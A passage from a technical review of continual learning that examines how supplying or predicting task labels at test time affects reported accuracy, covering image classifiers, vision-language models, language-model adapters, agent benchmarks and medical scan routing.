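Rios and Itti connected each predictor they compared to the same classifier, which used the predicted task to load a small set of task-specific settings. They tested the predictors on three sequences of tasks. The first was eight image datasets with 717 classes in total. The second was Permuted MNIST with 25 scramblings of the pixels. The third was ten groups of five related classes from CIFAR-100, such as fish or flowers. Except on Permuted MNIST, the predictors and the classifier used features from a frozen network pretrained on ImageNet.

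The table gives the percentage of tasks identified correctly, followed by the final classification accuracy:

| Source of the task label | Eight datasets | 25 scramblings | CIFAR-100 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 13.0 / 10.9 | 3.9 / 13.3 | 10.9 / 26.0 |
| Lowest entropy | 27.1 / 25.2 | 78.6 / 76.9 | 34.3 / 44.9 |
| One autoencoder per task | 79.6 / 45.4 | 100 / 91.2 | 56.6 / 53.4 |
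| Nearest prototype | 92.9 / 55.3 | 100 / 91.2 | 66.8 / 59.1 |
| Gaussian mixture | 93.9 / 55.8 | 100 / 91.2 | 68.0 / 59.4 |
| Oracle | 100 / 58.0 | 100 / 91.2 | 100 / 76.9 |

On the eight datasets, the Gaussian mixture came within 2.2 points of the oracle, using only five clusters per task and 82 kilobytes of memory. The complete system was far more accurate than replay (19.3 percent) or EWC (15.2 percent). But on CIFAR-100, the system was 17.5 points below the oracle even with the best predictor.

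Tasks from different datasets are easier to tell apart than tasks that all come from CIFAR-100, because the datasets differ in more than their classes. Among the eight datasets, SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, while VOC contains photographs of everyday scenes. A predictor can separate them by broad differences in colour, texture or framing, without recognizing any particular object. The CIFAR-100 images all come from the same source, so these differences are largely missing and the predictor has to rely on what the pictures show.

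The task is easiest to predict when the tasks are different scramblings of the same digits. In an ordinary MNIST image, the ink is near the middle and the edges are empty. Each scrambling moves the middle pixels to a different set of positions, so each task has a distinctive average image. A single prototype per task was enough to identify the task of almost every image.

The CIFAR-100 tasks in this experiment were also easier to tell apart than those in the usual random splits. All the fish were in one task, so an image that looked roughly like a fish could be assigned to it without identifying the species. A random split might put trout, tractors and orchids in one task and sharks in another. Those three classes don't look alike, and the predictor must distinguish trout from sharks to assign either to the right task, so it has to solve much of the class-incremental problem before it can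 supply the task label.

Even the 59.4 percent on CIFAR-100 is probably too high. With random task labels, the system scored 26.0 percent. It was given the right task for 10.9 percent of the images and classified 76.9 percent of those correctly, which accounts for only about 8 points. The other 18 most likely came from the output layer, because all ten tasks shared the same five units. The first type of fish and the first type of flower used the same unit, so the system could choose the wrong task and still pick the right unit one time in five. If the scoring counted these matches as correct, they added about 6 points to the 59.4, and the true class-incremental accuracy was closer to 53 percent.

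### Test inputs that arrive together

Some methods predict the task from a batch of test inputs, assuming they all belong to the same task. Combining the predictions for each input can make a weak predictor nearly perfect. Suppose a predictor identifies the task correctly for half of all single images and spreads its errors evenly over nine other tasks. In a batch of 50 images from one task, the right task will get about 25 votes and each wrong task about three, so the task with the most votes will almost always be the right one.

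The extra accuracy comes from knowing that every input in the batch belongs to the same task, even though the model isn't told which task. In a benchmark, this is possible only because the researchers used the task labels to sort the test data. In real use, inputs might be grouped naturally, for instance if a camera stays in one place for an hour, but a system that receives unrelated images one at a time can't rely on such grouping.

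iTAML, a method from 2020, uses batches in this way. With only one image in each batch, Kim and colleagues found that it reached 33.5 percent on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, almost 8 points less than HAT reached by simply taking the largest output. SupSup originally came with a batch procedure too. On CIFAR-10 with single images, that procedure gave 50.2 percent, compared with about 62 percent for taking the largest output. Kim and colleagues therefore used the largest output for SupSup in their own comparison, which makes its scores there a fairer guide to use on single images.

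*Replay-Free Continual Low-Rank Adaptation with Dynamic Memory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) measures the effect of predicting the task from a batch of test images instead of a single one. Its method, DualLoRA, adapts a pretrained image model by adding small weight updates for each task, and stores a set of characteristic feature directions per task. For a test image, DualLoRA measures how strongly the features align with each set and compares this profile with the average profile of each task. It then increases the outputs of the best-matching task's head, by an amount that depends on how much better that task matches than the runner-up. The batch version averages the features of all the images in the batch before the comparison.

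These are the final accuracies with ten tasks per dataset. ImageNet-R contains artistic and other non-standard depictions of 200 kinds of object.

| Task information at test time | ImageNet-R | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.60 | 86.65 | 85.61 |
| Predicted from one image | 76.23 | 89.13 | 86.42 |
| Predicted from a same-task batch | 81.17 | 90.94 | 87.74 |
| True task identity | 87.66 | 94.39 | 95.71 |

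On ImageNet-R, telling the model the true task identity adds 13 points. Predicting the identity from one image adds 1.6 points, and predicting it from a batch adds 6.6. Chen and colleagues present the batch version as an upper bound, but they also list it beside methods that classify each image separately. It beats InfLoRA, the strongest of those methods on ImageNet-R, by 7.1 points. The single-image version, which is the fair comparison, beats InfLoRA by 2.2.

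The same assumption appears in recent work on language models. *CRAFT* (Hossen, Siddika and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on eight tasks in sequence, including meeting summaries, science questions and code. At test time, the system averages the probability of each task over the first few prompts of a test task, then loads the settings learned for the most probable task and uses them for the whole test. It identified all eight tasks correctly, so its overall score of 39.45 was the same as with the true labels.

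Hossen and colleagues call this procedure task-agnostic. The model never receives the name of the task, but the prompts arrive already sorted by task, and it makes one decision per task instead of one per prompt. An assistant that receives a coding request followed by a science question would have to decide for each prompt. That might still be easy with these eight tasks, because their formats differ so much, but a score of eight correct decisions out of eight does not measure how well the model can identify the task from a single prompt.

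### Making wrong predictions less costly

Another way to manage without an oracle is to make the system depend less on the predicted task. *One Adapter, Many Tasks* (Fu, Lou and Yu, 2026) does this with FACET, which adds one trainable module, an adapter, to each layer of a frozen image model. All tasks share these adapters, and a task signal controls how they rescale and mix their features. At test time, small additional classifiers estimate the classes within each task, and the adapters receive the signal for the task whose class estimates have the lowest entropy.

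Fu and colleagues tested one finished model for each task length on ImageNet-R, changing only the task signal:

| Number of tasks | Tasks identified | Predicted signal | Random signal | Wrong signal | True signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53.83% | 80.66 | 78.07 | 77.54 | 86.38 |
| 20 | 49.05% | 79.97 | 75.80 | 75.49 | 81.62 |
| 50 | 15.21% | 76.63 | 76.59 | 76.47 | 78.72 |

FACET identifies only about half of the tasks correctly in the first two rows, yet with 20 tasks its final score is less than 2 points below its score with the true signal. A wrong signal only makes the features somewhat less suitable, because the final classifier still chooses among all 200 classes. For the same reason, the scores in the last column are not task-incremental. The adapters receive the true task identity, but it does not seem to rule out any answers, so the 86.38 percent is not comparable with the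 87.66 percent that DualLoRA reached when given the true task.

Two other design choices limit the damage from wrong predictions. During training, Fu and colleagues add random noise to the task signal so the network learns to tolerate errors in it. For sequences of 10 or 20 tasks, they also combine the prediction with a second one, made with the adapter switched off.

With 50 tasks, the predicted signal is no better than a random one, since the 0.04-point difference between them is smaller than the variation between random trials. FACET is robust to wrong predictions with this many tasks partly because even the right signal adds only about 2 points.

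The task signal matters much more in training than at test. With 20 tasks, a version of FACET without the signal reached 65.39 percent, while the normal version reached 75.49 percent even when the researchers deliberately gave it the wrong signal at every test. Task labels during training evidently helped the shared adapter learn with less interference, and most of that benefit remained when the label was wrong at test.

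Predicting the task also takes computing time, which an oracle saves. MOS and TUNA, two methods from 2025, keep a separate adapter for each task and run every test image through all of them. Fu and colleagues timed them on batches of 32 images. With 50 tasks, MOS took 1.4 seconds and TUNA took 1.3, compared with 0.03 for FACET. With 200 tasks, they took 5.7 and 6.3 seconds, compared with 0.04 for FACET. They were also slightly less accurate on ImageNet-R split into 20 tasks, at 77.9 and 77.5 percent, compared with 80.0 for FACET.

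All of these recent image results depend on the model's training before continual learning began. DualLoRA and FACET both use a model pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a very large collection of labelled photographs. The classes of ImageNet-R come from ImageNet, so the model has probably already learned to separate many of them.

Lin and colleagues controlled for this by pretraining without the 389 of 1,000 ImageNet classes that were the same as or similar to classes in the tests. On Tiny-ImageNet in ten tasks, TPL then reached 67.2 percent, against 72.5 for joint training. With all 1,000 classes in pretraining, TPL reached 83.9 percent and joint training 85.7. The overlap raised TPL's accuracy by almost 17 points and reduced its gap to joint training from 5.3 points to 1.8. The lower scores are a more realistic guide for a system that has to learn classes its pretraining did not cover.

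## Vision-language models, language models and agents

A vision-language model such as CLIP has no output units for particular classes, so an evaluation can give it the task label without ever using a task number. CLIP has an image encoder f and a text encoder g, which turn images and phrases into vectors in the same space. To classify an image x, the user writes a list C of candidate class names. The text encoder converts each name into a vector, usually inside a phrase such as "a photo of a husky", and the model picks the name whose vector is closest in direction to the image's:

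ŷ = argmax over c in C of cos(f(x), g(c))

The user can change C at any time without retraining, so CLIP can classify images for tasks it has never trained on, which is called zero-shot classification. But whoever writes C also decides which answers are possible. *Advancing Cross-domain Discriminability in Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models* (2024), which introduced the RAIL method, gives the example of a husky. If C contains only dog breeds, the model cannot mistake the husky for a car or a doughnut. Restricting C to one dataset's class names therefore has the same effect as masking the outputs of every other task.

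### Short lists and full lists

In the multi-domain task-incremental benchmark (MTIL), which is still in use, each task is a whole image dataset, and the model chooses only among the class names from the dataset that the test image came from. *Enhancing Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models via Dynamic Prefix Weighting* (2026) states that this gives the model the task identity. *Incremental Learning of Vision-Language Models via Task Subspace Projection and Dynamic LoRA* (2026) describes an accurate task identifier for each test image as crucial to the benchmark, since the wrong list of names would not contain the right answer.

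The RAIL paper proposed a stricter test, X-TAIL, where the model chooses among all 1,100 classes from ten datasets, including datasets it has not learned yet. *Black-Box Continual Learning for Vision-Language Models* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also requires a choice among all class names, because a deployed system cannot know in advance which task a user's image belongs to. It further restricts the learner to CLIP's outputs, as a cloud service would, so the learner cannot change the model or inspect its weights.

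RAIL satisfies both conditions. It leaves CLIP frozen and fits a classifier W to an expanded version of its image features by ridge regression:

W = (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹ ΦᵀY

Each row of Φ holds the features of one training image, Y holds the correct classes, and λ keeps the weights small. Both ΦᵀΦ and ΦᵀY are sums over training images, so RAIL can add each new dataset's contribution without keeping the old images. The result is identical to the classifier it would get from all the datasets at once. RAIL therefore forgets nothing, and it can compare classes that never appeared together in training. (A second version, Dual-RAIL, is usually more accurate but stores the features of every training image.)

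When RAIL is given the dataset's identity, it reduces to a separate classifier for each dataset, which is what Farquhar and Gal recommended when tasks are known. Using CLIP's zero-shot guess to choose among these classifiers gave a final accuracy 7.5 points lower on average than having RAIL compare all the learned classes directly.

Li and colleagues' method, BETA, instead learns one vector per class name, starting from the text encoder's vector for that name. It stores a small statistical model of each old class's image features and draws synthetic features from these models when it trains on new classes. This form of replay added 6.9 points to final accuracy. Over ten datasets, BETA reached 85.4 percent with 50,000 trainable parameters, while the version of RAIL that stores no features reached 82.8 percent with 18 million.

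BETA also adjusts its class vectors during the test, using batches of images that it classifies confidently. It keeps these adjustments from one test dataset to the next, which suggests that the images arrive sorted by dataset. If so, the method may benefit from the grouping, and shuffling the images would make the test stricter.

### What the short list is worth

Sun, Barbato and colleagues (2026), in *TASSO*, scored methods on the same data with both kinds of list. They trained CLIP on eight datasets in sequence, including aircraft, satellite images, flowers, food and cars. These are the final accuracies, averaged over eight task orders:

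| Method | One dataset's names | All 694 names | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 75.17 | 73.94 | 1.23 |
| Learning without forgetting | 78.81 | 76.39 | 2.42 |
| iCaRL | 78.55 | 77.40 | 1.15 |
| ZSCL | 82.92 | 81.46 | 1.46 |
| TASSO | 85.89 | 85.15 | 0.74 |

The task label adds at most 2.4 points here, whereas an unprotected network on Split CIFAR-100 dropped from 61 percent to 8 without it. Providing the label also masks little of the forgetting. Sequential fine-tuning is about 11 points behind TASSO in both columns, probably because it damages the model's ability to tell one car or aircraft from another, and a shorter list of classes cannot restore that ability.

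The gap is small partly because these datasets look very different from one another, and partly because TASSO leaves the text encoder frozen. The vectors for old class names therefore don't change, and all classes share a common scale, unlike the separately trained heads described in the theory section.

The gap can be much larger with other datasets. *Advancing Cross-domain Discriminability in Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models* reports results with short lists, after training on five images per class, and with the full list, after training on 16. Ten datasets appear in both experiments. The table gives the average final accuracy over those ten, and the accuracy on EuroSAT, which contains satellite images of ten kinds of land:

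| Method | Ten datasets, short lists | Ten datasets, full list | EuroSAT, short list | EuroSAT, full list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no further training | 65.0 | 58.5 | 54.9 | 36.7 |
| ZSCL | 67.8 | 63.4 | 60.2 | 35.2 |
| MoE-Adapters | 76.2 | 70.5 | 82.3 | 32.8 |
| Dual-RAIL | 78.5 | 82.4 | 79.5 | 87.0 |

The number of training images cannot affect the first row. CLIP loses 6.5 points there without any continual learning, so that loss comes from the harder question. (The two runs must have differed in some other detail, because CLIP did slightly better on cars with the full list, which is impossible if everything else is the same.)

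MoE-Adapters, which adds small trainable modules to CLIP and sends each input to some of them, is 2.3 points behind Dual-RAIL with the short lists. With the full list, it is 11.9 points behind, even though both methods had about three times as many training images, and it does worse on EuroSAT than CLIP with no further training.

The likely cause is SUN397, which covers 397 kinds of scene and is among these ten datasets but not among TASSO's eight. A model can easily match a satellite image of a forest or a river to the name of a scene. A small gap on one set of datasets is therefore weak evidence about a system whose classes overlap more. Even the 1,100-class list may have less overlap than a real one, because the researchers left out CIFAR-100 to avoid duplicating classes from other datasets.

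### Choosing an adapter for a language model

Storing a separate copy of a large language model for every task would take a great deal of space. An adapter is a much smaller set of weights added to a frozen model. The usual type, LoRA, replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are long, thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, and B and A have an inner dimension of 8, the adapter has 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. With one adapter per task, the system has to load the right one for each input.

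A language model that misidentifies its task can give the wrong kind of answer. *GRID* (2025) points out that sentiment analysis, logical inference and question answering have different sets of valid answers, which do not combine naturally into one growing list of classes. Without a task identifier, the model must infer what kind of task it faces. The paper shows that ProgPrompt, an earlier method, sometimes gives answers outside the task's label set under this condition.

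Language tasks are hard to place among the three settings. If every answer is text, all tasks share the same output space, which suggests domain-incremental learning. But a domain-incremental model should not need the task identity, and the sentence "The film was dull" does not by itself specify whether a language model should classify its sentiment or translate it into French.

*Continuous QA Learning with Structured Prompts* (Zheng, 2022) labels its sequence of eight question-answering datasets domain-incremental. Its system, Diana, used T5-base, a small language model by current standards, and added learned vectors called soft prompts to each question. Some prompts were shared by all questions, while others were specific to one answer format or one dataset. Diana chose the dataset's prompt by comparing the question with a stored key for each dataset. Training gradually replaced the true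 dataset label with Diana's own prediction, so that the model would learn to handle wrong predictions.

| Method | Task identity at test time | Stored examples per task | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProQA | Given | 0 | 50.69 |
| ProQA with replay | Given | 50 | 54.00 |
| AdapterCL | Predicted | 0 | 48.08 |
| Diana without stored examples | Predicted | 0 | 50.30 |
| Diana | Predicted | 50 | 55.93 |
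| AFPER, a replay method | Not used | 50 | 52.69 |
| Joint training | Not used | – | 59.23 |

Diana identified the right dataset for only 67 percent of questions, yet it scored higher than ProQA with replay, which received the true dataset identity. The two systems also differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't show whether having the identity helps. Running Diana with the true identity would have isolated that effect. Zheng tested Diana without dataset-specific prompts, and the score fell to 53.87. Those prompts therefore added about two points even though Diana often chose the wrong one, probably because the model and the other prompts were shared across datasets.

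Bad selection does more damage when the stored parts are less alike. In CRAFT, Hossen and colleagues store small edits to a language model's internal activations. Similar tasks share one set of edits, and each task also has a private set. Averaging its task predictions over several test prompts cost CRAFT nothing compared with the true labels, but simpler ways of choosing did much worse:

| How the system chooses | Edits it uses | Score |
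|---|---|---|
| True task identity | Shared and private | 39.45 |
| True task identity | Shared only | 33.77 |
| Average of all shared sets | Shared only | 32.44 |
| Lowest perplexity | Shared only | 25.55 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so the last row uses the edits under which the model best predicts the test prompts. This rule picked the same set for all eight tasks and was right for three of them. It scored 8.2 points below the second row, which uses the same kind of edits. It also scored below a single LoRA adapter trained on all the tasks in sequence with no protection against forgetting, which reached 29.73.

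### When the prompt states the task

The best reason to expect less trouble in language models is that users usually say what they want. A prompt that begins "Summarize this meeting" already identifies the task, and so does the film review above once the user adds "Translate into French". In the terms of the theory section, the uncertainty about the task given the input, H(C | X), is then close to zero, so a separate task label would give an ideal reader almost no new information.

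Giving the model an instruction in the prompt differs from using an evaluation script that loads the summarization adapter before the model reads anything. A deployed model would also receive the instruction, since it is part of the input, but the information supplied by the script would have to come from another source, perhaps a menu or a separate classifier. In both kinds of test, the model may be said to have "known the task", but only the test that relies on the instruction measures whether the system can act on what the user wrote.

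The evaluations in this section differ in this respect:

| Evaluation | What identifies the task | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| MTIL | A list of one dataset's class names | The evaluation script |
| X-TAIL and the black-box benchmark | The content of the image | The input |
| ProQA in Zheng's experiments | A task identity supplied with each question | The evaluation script |
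| TRACE, as used to test CRAFT | The wording of several prompts from one task | The input, already sorted by task |

A system can choose the wrong adapter even when the prompt contains an instruction. Hossen and colleagues apply some of CRAFT's edits to the first few tokens of each prompt because the instructions are there. Given the same prompts, the perplexity rule chose the wrong adapter for five of the eight tasks. The better selector, a set of small classifiers trained on stored prompts, chose correctly every time, so the prompts contained enough information to identify the right adapter.

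Benchmark prompts may also make the choice too easy. If every summarization prompt starts with the same sentence, a selector can identify the task from that sentence as reliably as from a task number. Real users phrase the same request in many ways and may ask for two things at once.

An instruction can also name the task but omit the information the model most needs. The question "How many verified purchases are there?" is clear, but answering it may require knowing how a particular company's database records purchases. An assistant that has worked with the database before should do better than one that hasn't.

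### Agents that learn on the job

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests for this kind of improvement. An agent, here a language model that can take actions such as querying databases, works through a sequence of related jobs and can carry information from one to the next. Each of the six sequences has a hidden pattern that the agent can learn only from experience. Two or three experts in the field reviewed whether each sequence was realistic and whether experience should help.

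| Sequence | Jobs | What the prompt provides | What the agent has to discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database questions | 40 | The question and a limit on queries | The layout and units, which change after question 20 |
| Bug fixes | 19 | The repository and a bug report | Where the relevant code and tests are |
| Disease studies | 20 | The study's name and its patient data | How variables correspond across studies |
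| Poker hands | 120 | The cards, chips and recent play | The opponent's style, which changes four times |
| Sales forecasts | 12 | The year, one store and its recent sales | Growth patterns shared by all the stores |
| Radio monitoring | 90 | The signals in the current scan | Transmitters that are silent at the moment |

The prompt always makes the job clear, but it does not always identify the current phase of the sequence, the closest equivalent of a task in the earlier experiments. When the bug reports move to a new repository, the agent can tell because the prompt names the repository. In the database sequence, nobody tells the agent that the layout has changed, so it has to notice that its old knowledge no longer works.

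The three settings describe this benchmark poorly. In those settings, a model learns a set of tasks and is then tested on all of them. Here every job both tests the model and gives it a chance to learn, and there is no growing list of classes. Asawa and colleagues cite van de Ven and colleagues' 2022 article only as background on how researchers measure continual learning.

Poker comes closest to domain-incremental learning, because the agent always chooses among folding, calling and raising while the unnamed opponent changes. But the best action depends on the opponent, so it helps the agent to work out which one it faces. Two of the opponents return later in the sequence. The database sequence fits less well because some old knowledge becomes false and the agent has to discard it.

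To separate learning from general ability, Asawa and colleagues run each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting every job afresh. The normalized gain is

G = (r_experienced − r_fresh) / (r_max − r_fresh)

where r is the average reward and r_max is the highest reward possible. A system that improves from 0.40 to 0.55 when the maximum is 1 has a gain of 25 percent, because it achieved a quarter of the improvement available to it. A second measure, normalized reward, compares every system with the same reference, GPT-5.4 starting each job afresh.

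The simplest system keeps the whole history of earlier jobs in the model's context, the text it can read while working. This is in-context learning, and it changes no weights. The alternatives include a notepad that the model edits itself, Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons. The table gives averages over the six sequences, in percent:

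| Model | Memory | Reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 22.3 | 25.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 3.5 | 18.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1 | 20.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 15.1 | 20.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 4.6 | 8.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history | −5.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | −0.2 | 9.4 |

Simple in-context learning achieved the best overall result, and with GPT-5.4 it cost \$18.40 per run, compared with \$62.80 for ACE. Asawa and colleagues conclude that it outperforms dedicated memory systems, but the advantage was not clear in every comparison. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 equalled the full history on gain, and its lower reward was within the margin of error. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad did slightly better than the full history on both gain and reward, again within the margin of error.

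The sequences are also fairly short, which favours keeping the full history in context. An agent that works for months will accumulate more history than its context can hold and will need to select or compress it. The tests cover models released by April 2026 and include no systems that update their weights, so the scores may not hold for newer models or other ways of learning.

Examples from earlier tasks in a model's context can interfere with the current task even though the weights stay fixed. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (Li, Ding and Hu, 2026) analyses a simplified, one-layer version of attention, the mechanism language models use to combine information from their context. When the prompt contains examples from several regression tasks in sequence, this model weights the examples from the current task and all earlier ones equally. Suppose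 the first task follows the rule y = 2x and the second y = −2x, with the same number of examples for each. The model averages the two and predicts roughly zero for the second task. Adding equal numbers of examples to both tasks would not help, because the average would stay the same. Full-size language models can focus on the relevant part of a prompt, so they need not fail this badly, but they need some way to tell which part is relevant.

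Asawa and colleagues looked for a related problem by measuring gain on the first job after each change of phase, before the agent has any feedback from the new phase. GPT-5.4 with its full history and ACE both showed almost no gain on these jobs. Nearly all of their improvement came from repeated jobs within a phase. In the database sequence, agents often kept relying on early, incorrect assumptions even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. Adding a line to the prompt to announce that the database had changed, or to name the poker opponent, would directly test how much a task label helps an agent.

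## When the task is known in use

Withholding the task label makes a test harder, but not always more realistic. Van de Ven and colleagues give learning different sports as an example of task-incremental learning, because a player normally knows which sport to play. If a system will always have this information in use, a class-incremental test measures an ability the system doesn't need. And where one input fits several tasks, as a photograph of a labrador might, the correct answer depends on the task label.

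Farquhar and Gal objected that continual learning is unnecessary when the task is known, since a separate model for each task forgets nothing. Van de Ven and colleagues conclude instead that avoiding forgetting is the wrong goal for this setting. The harder problems are sharing what the tasks have in common, using one task to improve another, and balancing accuracy against the amount of computation. Completely separate networks can't transfer anything between tasks, and their total size grows with every task.

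Van de Ven and colleagues point out in their supplement that template-based classification turns class-incremental learning into task-incremental learning with one class per task. Progress on task-incremental learning can therefore also help when no task label is available at test time.

The usual task-incremental test may understate how much a task label can help. On Permuted MNIST, an unprotected network scored 78.9 percent without the label and 79.3 percent when the label was used to select an output head. When the label was instead used to switch off a different random 60 percent of the hidden units for each task, it scored 90.6 percent. The same change raised EWC's score from 94.8 to 96.9 percent.

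### A baseline that cannot forget

Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that task-incremental learning has a reputation for being easy because "the bar is often set too low". Researchers usually compare a method with a single network trained on the tasks in sequence, without protection against forgetting. Van de Ven and colleagues propose a stricter comparison, which divides the available parameters among separate small networks, one for each task.

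For Split CIFAR-100, each of the ten small networks has two layers of 400 units, in place of the standard network's two layers of 2,000. Together the small networks have about 5.7 million weights in these layers and their outputs, compared with 6.2 million in the large one. These are the task-incremental scores:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Difference from separate networks |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-inspired replay (BI-R) | 79.14 | +2.31 |
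| Learning without forgetting (LwF) | 78.59 | +1.76 |
| Separate networks | 76.83 | – |
| Experience replay | 76.43 | −0.40 |
| EWC | 76.34 | −0.49 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 74.84 | −1.99 |
| A-GEM | 73.30 | −3.53 |
| Deep generative replay | 71.40 | −5.43 |
| Context-dependent gating | 69.86 | −6.97 |
| No protection | 61.43 | −15.40 |

EWC beats the unprotected network by 15 points, but ten small networks do at least as well without any method for preventing forgetting. Of the methods that share one network, only LwF and BI-R score higher than the small networks. BI-R also uses more parameters than they do, because it needs a generative model to produce the features of earlier tasks that it replays.

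This result supports the task-incremental setting, because LwF shows that a shared network can outperform separate ones. It also weakens many results reported in the setting, since a large gain over an unprotected network may be no more than separate networks would achieve. Split CIFAR-100 leaves little room to measure transfer, because joint training scores 78.78 percent, less than two points above the separate networks. The separate networks also share the frozen convolutional layers, so the comparison barely tests the value of sharing early visual features.

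Ramesh and Chaudhari (2021), in *Model Zoo*, found an even stronger version of the same problem. They trained a separate small network for each of 20 tasks, with five CIFAR-100 classes per task. Together these networks had 2.42 million weights and reached 90.2 percent accuracy, while the highest earlier score in their comparison was 80.0 percent. But most of the earlier methods had made only one pass through each task's data. With one pass, the small networks scored 71.6 percent, against 68.5 percent for the best of those methods, which had also divided the classes into tasks differently.

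Ramesh and Chaudhari then showed that transfer can be substantial. Their method, Model Zoo, adds a new network at each step and trains it on the current task together with some earlier ones. At test time, it uses the task label to select every network trained on that task and averages their predictions. This raised accuracy from 91.9 percent with separate networks to 95.0 percent on Split CIFAR-100, and from 86.3 to 96.8 percent on Split miniImageNet. Averaging alone does not explain the gain, since in a one-pass test on miniImageNet, Model Zoo scored 81.1 percent, compared with 67.3 percent for an ensemble of separately trained networks. But Model Zoo stores all the earlier data, and on CIFAR-100 it took about 14 times as long per image as a single separate network.

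Task-incremental learning seems to help most when the tasks are related. *Rehearsal-Free Modular and Compositional Continual Learning for Language Models* (2024) reports that its task-incremental method beat separately trained modules by 7.8 and 4.4 points on two benchmarks with closely related tasks. The advantage was smaller on less similar tasks.

### Brain scans from known scanners

Medical imaging offers a plausible source of task labels, because a hospital may record which scanner produced an image. Karani, Chaitanya and colleagues (2018), in *A Lifelong Learning Approach to Brain MR Segmentation Across Scanners and Protocols*, trained a network to mark structures such as the hippocampus in brain scans. All the scanners and scan types share the network's filters, but each has its own settings for batch normalization, an operation that rescales signals inside the network:

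BN(x) = γ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the signals, γ and β are a learned scale and shift, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. To add a new scanner, the researchers fit new settings with four labelled scans and leave the filters unchanged. They also keep the old settings, so performance on the earlier scanners does not change.

The network first learned from three groups of scans and then received two new groups. The table shows the Dice score, which measures overlap with the reference outline and runs from 0 to 1:

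| Scans | Settings from the three earlier groups | Own settings | Separate network trained on 20 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| First new group | 0.43, 0.03, 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Second new group | 0.01, 0.29, 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

The system is useful on the new scans when it is given the right label, but a wrong label can make it useless. It has no suitable settings for a scan from an unknown scanner. Karani and colleagues can find the closest existing settings by trying each one, but this requires labelled scans from the new scanner.

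The label mattered much less for the three original groups, which the network had learned together. A version that used the same settings for all three scored at most 0.02 lower. So the label was valuable mainly because it let the researchers add scanners later without changing the rest of the network.

The researchers used public datasets and knew which group each scan belonged to, so the label was never wrong or missing. They took their reference outlines from other software rather than from human experts. In practice, the scanner label may be harder to get. *Rethinking domain generalization in medical image segmentation* (2025) reports that the records needed to group images by scanner or protocol are often unavailable, and instead treats each image as its own domain.

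### Labels that choose an algorithm

Some radiology departments already use image records to decide which algorithm to run. *State of the AI*, published in February 2026, describes DEWEY, a system that reads the DICOM tags of each new study. These tags are part of the standard format for medical images and record details such as the type of scan and the part of the body. DEWEY uses rules to match the tags to algorithms, and staff check the rules during a limited rollout before an algorithm enters full use. This setup is closer to the separate-networks baseline than to one network that learns in sequence, but it relies on the same kind of label.

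The tags can be wrong because staff sometimes choose a preset protocol intended for another part of the body, as *Large-Scale Integration of DICOM Metadata into HL7-FHIR for Medical Research* (2025) found. A single CT study can also contain several series of images, only some of which suit a given algorithm. According to *A Multi-Model, Pixel-Native Framework for Automated Computed Tomography Series Labeling and Characterization* (September 2026), the tags are often too incomplete or ambiguous to route these series automatically, so people still select them by hand.

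Tariq, Vernooij and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of standardized DICOM labels assigned by a hybrid AI tool*, measured how accurate such labels are after software has cleaned them up. The tool was in use at a company that reads scans for about 40 NHS trusts in the United Kingdom. A radiologist checked its labels against the images. These are the results for the body part in CT studies:

| Study | Correct when labelled | No label | Correct label, of all cases |
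|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 94 of 98 | 7 of 105 | 90% |
| Abdomen | 132 of 132 | 27 of 159 | 83% |
| Whole body | 33 of 40 | 2 of 42 | 79% |
| Head | 36 of 41 | 1 of 42 | 86% |
| Facial bones | 67 of 67 | 6 of 73 | 92% |

Tariq and colleagues exclude unlabelled cases when they calculate accuracy, which gives 100 percent for the abdomen. A system that needs a label for every case would have a correct one only 83 percent of the time. The tool was more reliable on other labels, always distinguishing CT from X-ray and always naming the right body part for X-rays of the chest, neck and knee. When the tags are incomplete, the tool also analyses the image itself, so some of its labels are predictions from the input.

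Raw tags can be much less complete. In *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025) looked for the direction of view in one descriptive field for 22,274 X-rays. Only 56.5 percent had it there, and in 2.9 percent of those the field would have mislabelled a side view as frontal.

An image with a correct tag can still be routed to an algorithm that is unreliable for it. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* (2024) describes a clinical system that easily accepts images from new scanners, but warns that the algorithms may not be accurate on them.

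Lemke, González and colleagues (2024) address this problem in *Distribution-Aware Replay for Continual MRI Segmentation*. Their system learns the distribution of image features and uses it both for replay and to detect scans on which the model is likely to fail. They note that most continual learning methods ignore such unexpected inputs. They tested the system on hippocampus and prostate scans.

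### When the label would give away the diagnosis

A hospital may know which scanner it used without knowing which disease a patient has. If each task introduces new diseases, the task label reveals part of the diagnosis. Verma, Jin and colleagues (2023) therefore tested only class-incremental learning in *Privacy-preserving continual learning methods for medical image classification*. They divided retinal scans into three tasks. The first contained healthy eyes and one disease, the second only diabetic macular edema, and the third only drusen (deposits under the retina), so the label for either of the last two tasks would have given the model the diagnosis.

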